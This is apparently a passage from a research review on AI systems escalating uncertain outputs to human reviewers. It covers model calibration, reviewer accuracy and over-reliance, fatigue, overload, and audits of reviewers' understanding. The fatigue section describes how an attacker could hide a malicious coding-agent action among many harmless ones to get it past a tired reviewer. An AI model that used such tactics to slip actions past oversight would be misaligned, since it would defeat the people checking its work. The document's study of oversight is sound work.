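All but two of the thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were so cautious that their estimated thresholds exceeded 100%. Size didn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily.

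None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about the cost of a mistake. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, the best threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave two models this cost ratio, more room to reason, or both, and measured how often they made the lower-cost choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
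| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of using the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of acting, then comparing it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, including on a type of task that wasn't in its training.

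But this model had learned to do arithmetic with an accuracy figure that someone else supplied. When the researchers left the figure out, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still made the cheaper choice about 84% of the time overall, because at extreme cost ratios almost any figure leads to the same decision. At a cost ratio of four, where the figure does affect the decision, it made the cheaper choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

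The untrained models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some decisions about toxic comments. An operator who wants a model to escalate the right cases therefore has to measure the model's accuracy separately for each type of case, using verdicts that don't come from the model.

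## Studies of how well human reviewers perform

Most guarantees for escalation depend on the outside check being right, but human reviewers often make mistakes. Their errors are partly predictable, so an operator can measure them and allow for some of them.

### How often people are right on escalated cases

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from a realistic sample of answers to users, and a separate group of skilled human raters supplied the reference verdicts. The 475 participants, recruited online through Prolific, were not professional fact-checkers but could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six people judged each sentence on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker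 with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

If five people each independently had a 75.1% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was lower because people tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, much as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with its most common verdict. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Sending them to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct verdicts. The human majority was still wrong on about 80 of the 280, all of which would count as correct under a theorem that treats the human majority's verdict as the truth.

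It follows from the same figures that, on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. Escalating everything would therefore have made the system less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

### Why confidence alone cannot say whom to follow

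Jain and colleagues knew where people did better than the AI because they had reference verdicts to check both against. Without such verdicts, combining two parties' judgments may give poor results, even if each party estimates its own reliability perfectly.

Suppose an expert and an AI checker each estimate the probability that an output is correct. Both are *calibrated*, meaning that when either gives outputs a 75% chance of being correct, 75% of them are. Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning the two estimates into a verdict will sometimes be less accurate than both the expert and the checker, unless it essentially always follows the same one of them.

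The table gives a small example for the rule "follow whoever is more confident", meaning whoever's estimate is further from 50%.

| Outputs | AI's estimate | Expert's estimate | Rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong | 75% | 33% | Accept (mistake) |
| 1 correct | 100% | 33% | Accept |
| 6 correct | 75% | 100% | Accept |
| 2 wrong | 33% | 75% | Accept (mistake) |
| 1 correct | 33% | 100% | Accept |
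| 6 correct | 100% | 75% | Accept |

Both parties are calibrated. The AI, for instance, gives eight outputs a 75% chance of being correct, and six of them are. If either party decided alone, accepting every output it rates above 50%, it would get 15 of the 18 right. The rule gets 14 right, and so does averaging the two estimates.

In their proof, Peng and colleagues construct a situation like this for every rule. A rule that doesn't always follow the expert overrides the expert for some pair of estimates. They build a set of cases around that pair in which overriding is a mistake, so the rule does worse than the expert and no better than the AI. They then do the same with the roles reversed and combine the two sets. The top and bottom halves of the table are two such sets.

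Records of past cases would solve the problem here by showing that outputs with one estimate of 75% and one of 33% are always wrong. A designer who rejected those outputs would get all 18 right. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge behind successful methods of combining judgments: data on how the parties' estimates jointly relate to the truth, and an assurance that the parties err independently. Nobody can normally give that assurance for a person and an AI system.

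The one exception is a rule that follows the AI unless the expert is completely certain. This is safe because a calibrated expert who gives 0% or 100% is never wrong. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, since it may be far off in the cases where the AI disagrees.

Escalating whenever the AI's confidence is low is also a rule of this kind, so calibration can't guarantee that it will help. The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts scored by accuracy, and it shows that such rules can fail, but not how often they do. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which most studies didn't find that people and AI together did better than either alone.

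### When advice misleads the reviewer

Jain and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers the AI's work improves their verdicts, using ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, while the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

On the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, the only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

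Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than the unaided group, even though the screen warned them that the evidence and summary might mislead. This *over-reliance* cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing people two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't improve their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the long texts.

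The results changed with practice. In a later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard cases, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced the odds of a correct human verdict by about a quarter.

Practice may also explain much of the gain in the study's best result. When people with quotations decided the hard cases, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, two percentage points more than with unaided people in the first round. But earlier participants could join the later group, and practised people without any help reached 90.3%.

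Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and didn't make them significantly faster on average.

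### Errors that reviewers seldom see

People who review a good generator's output rarely see an error. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites earlier research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. As an example, Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. A peer reviewer could have caught these by looking them up.

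Even an attentive reviewer may reject more correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer then rejects seven wrong outputs and about 50 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

It is also hard to measure how well reviewers catch rare errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example for graders that applies equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 items have defects, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one of them halves the measured detection rate.

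*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them. The arithmetic is the same as for release rules, so a reviewer who catches all 59 planted errors probably misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and planting many of them makes errors more common, which may keep the reviewer more alert.

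### A simulation of tired reviewers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when each escalation tires the reviewer. An AI guard scored 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, such as deleting files or deploying software, and escalated those above a threshold. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 dangerous enough to block or to need a person's approval.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first *C* reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

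| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating everything was less safe than escalating selectively in all three cases. Turan makes clear that the simulation assumes a fatigue curve, and nobody measured real reviewers. Unlike real people, the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break.

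Turan attributes the result to fatigue, but it also depends on the guard's scores. Even the exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions, so every extra review catches something on average. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, escalating every action would be safest. Selective escalation helps in this model only because the guard tends to let through the less dangerous actions, which leaves the reviewer fresher for the others.

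An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack has a 40% chance of success if the attacker adds 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless ones. With about 250, the chance of success reaches 80% under either policy.

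### More output than people can read

According to research that Naito cites, patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for similar pressure in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Reviewers therefore seem to have written about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Even so, the share of changes formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% among those with no detected AI use. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved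 or that automated tools had already caught the minor problems.

Naito's own contribution is a theoretical model, not fitted to data, of institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The reviewers' load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. Suppose an institution starts with twice the reviewing capacity it needs and hires nobody, while its load grows 30% a year. The load exceeds capacity after about 2.6 years, and doubling the number of reviewers would add only another 2.6 years. Reducing annual growth to 15% at the start would instead extend the original 2.6 years to about five.

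Naito therefore proposes that institutions cap the load they accept, measured by features anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims. In simulations with assumed parameters, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The argument doesn't apply if review capacity can grow as fast as the load in percentage terms. Overload is also less of a problem for a company that reviews its own AI system's work, because the company can slow the system down.

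Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a model in which the cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce experts. More experienced experts work faster but charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half as long but charges two and a half times as much per hour, each check costs 25% more. When checking costs more than a firm is willing to pay, the firm has an incentive to use the output unchecked.

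The model also predicts a shortage of future reviewers, because people gain experience partly by doing routine work that AI takes over. If study and practice matter equally and routine practice falls by 90% with nothing to replace it, the model's equation implies that the stock of experience eventually falls by about two-thirds. The equation is assumed rather than measured, though Jain and colleagues' participants did improve with practice. Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on simulated cases to make up for the lost practice.

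### When the human reference is wrong

Studies of human reviewers need reference answers to determine which verdicts were right, and those answers usually come from people too. If a reference answer is wrong, a reviewer's correct verdict can count as a mistake.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of six collections of physics problems. Physicists who knew each problem's subfield checked whether the question was well posed and the reference solution correct before judging the model's answer. They attributed each error to the benchmark, the grading or the model. In two of the collections they repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by stating a missing boundary condition, and in the other four they dropped them. The audit showed that the models were closer to full marks on leading benchmarks than their original scores had suggested.

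Errors in human reference verdicts can make a good verifier look worse than a bad one. If 5% of the reference verdicts are wrong, a perfect verifier will score 95%, while one that copies every human mistake will score 100%. An operator who uses those verdicts to choose a verifier or set its threshold will favor the one that copies the mistakes. Rechecking only the cases where the verifier disagrees with the reference will find some of these errors, but not those the verifier shares.

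In this audit, a physicist who knew the subfield could judge each problem, but some tasks are too broad for any single expert to judge in full.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from partial judgments like this. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. A randomly chosen specialist says only whether the correct answer lies in their field, and a "no" rules out one option.

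If the AI is right, it never picks an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. If it is wrong, it picks the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options, because the method chooses among the wrong options at random. With four options, an AI that picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time must be wrong about 15% of the time. In general, if *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

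Each "no" carries less information than a full answer. For an AI with 85% accuracy and four options, an equally precise estimate takes about 3.4 times as many "no" answers as full answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes about 71 times as many.

GPT-5-nano's estimated accuracy on medical exam questions, averaged over three runs, was 92.9% from 300 full answers and 92.7% from 300 rule-outs, but the standard deviation was nearly twice as large with rule-outs. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% from full answers and 10.8% from rule-outs, even with 15 times as many rule-outs. Combining both kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

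Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts in these tests from the benchmarks' answer keys instead of asking specialists, so every rule-out was as reliable as the key. Real specialists make mistakes, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If, with four options, specialists wrongly said "no" to one in ten cases that do belong to their field, an AI with 85% accuracy would appear to have about 77%.

The method also estimates average accuracy and usually can't determine whether the AI is right in a particular case. For example, if the AI diagnoses a lung disease, the heart specialist's "no" doesn't show whether that diagnosis is right.

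### Testing whether reviewers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to do much of their AI research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, these people explain the design, code, decisions and results without help from AI. On each important point, at least one of them must be able to answer. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work until the people responsible can show they understand it.

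If teams would fail on a quarter of pieces of work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will also make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

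Nobody has yet tested whether these audits reduce errors. The decline in comments on open-source code suggests a problem, but not that audits would solve it. A team that understands a design thoroughly may still miss a mistake in it. The audits test whether a reviewer was in a position to judge the work, while planted errors test whether the reviewer judges correctly.

### When a person's verdict adds information

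When a person and an AI checker give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is right. Following the person therefore improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of their disagreements. The human majority met this test on Jain and colleagues' 280 least certain sentences, but not on the rest. An operator has to run the comparison separately for each kind of case, and repeat it as the reviewers gain experience or the AI changes. If false acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, a reviewer who is right in fewer than half of the disagreements may still be useful.

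A reviewer who has seen the AI's verdict may repeat it, so the operator should record the reviewer's own verdict before showing the AI's. The strongest reason to escalate to a person is that they have something the verifier lacks, such as knowledge of a customer's wishes, a test result or training in a field the AI handles badly.

When a reviewer approves everything, the generator may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The operator can't tell which from the approvals alone, and needs planted errors or an independent second review to find out. Even a careful reviewer has no effect if the system ignores the verdict. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, in which a rejection is recorded but the action can still go ahead, from gates, in which a rejection blocks the action.

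If a reviewer lacks the information, time or authority that Amer and colleagues consider necessary for oversight, escalating an output to them adds only a signature. The signature may determine who is blamed for a mistake, but it is not evidence that the output is right.
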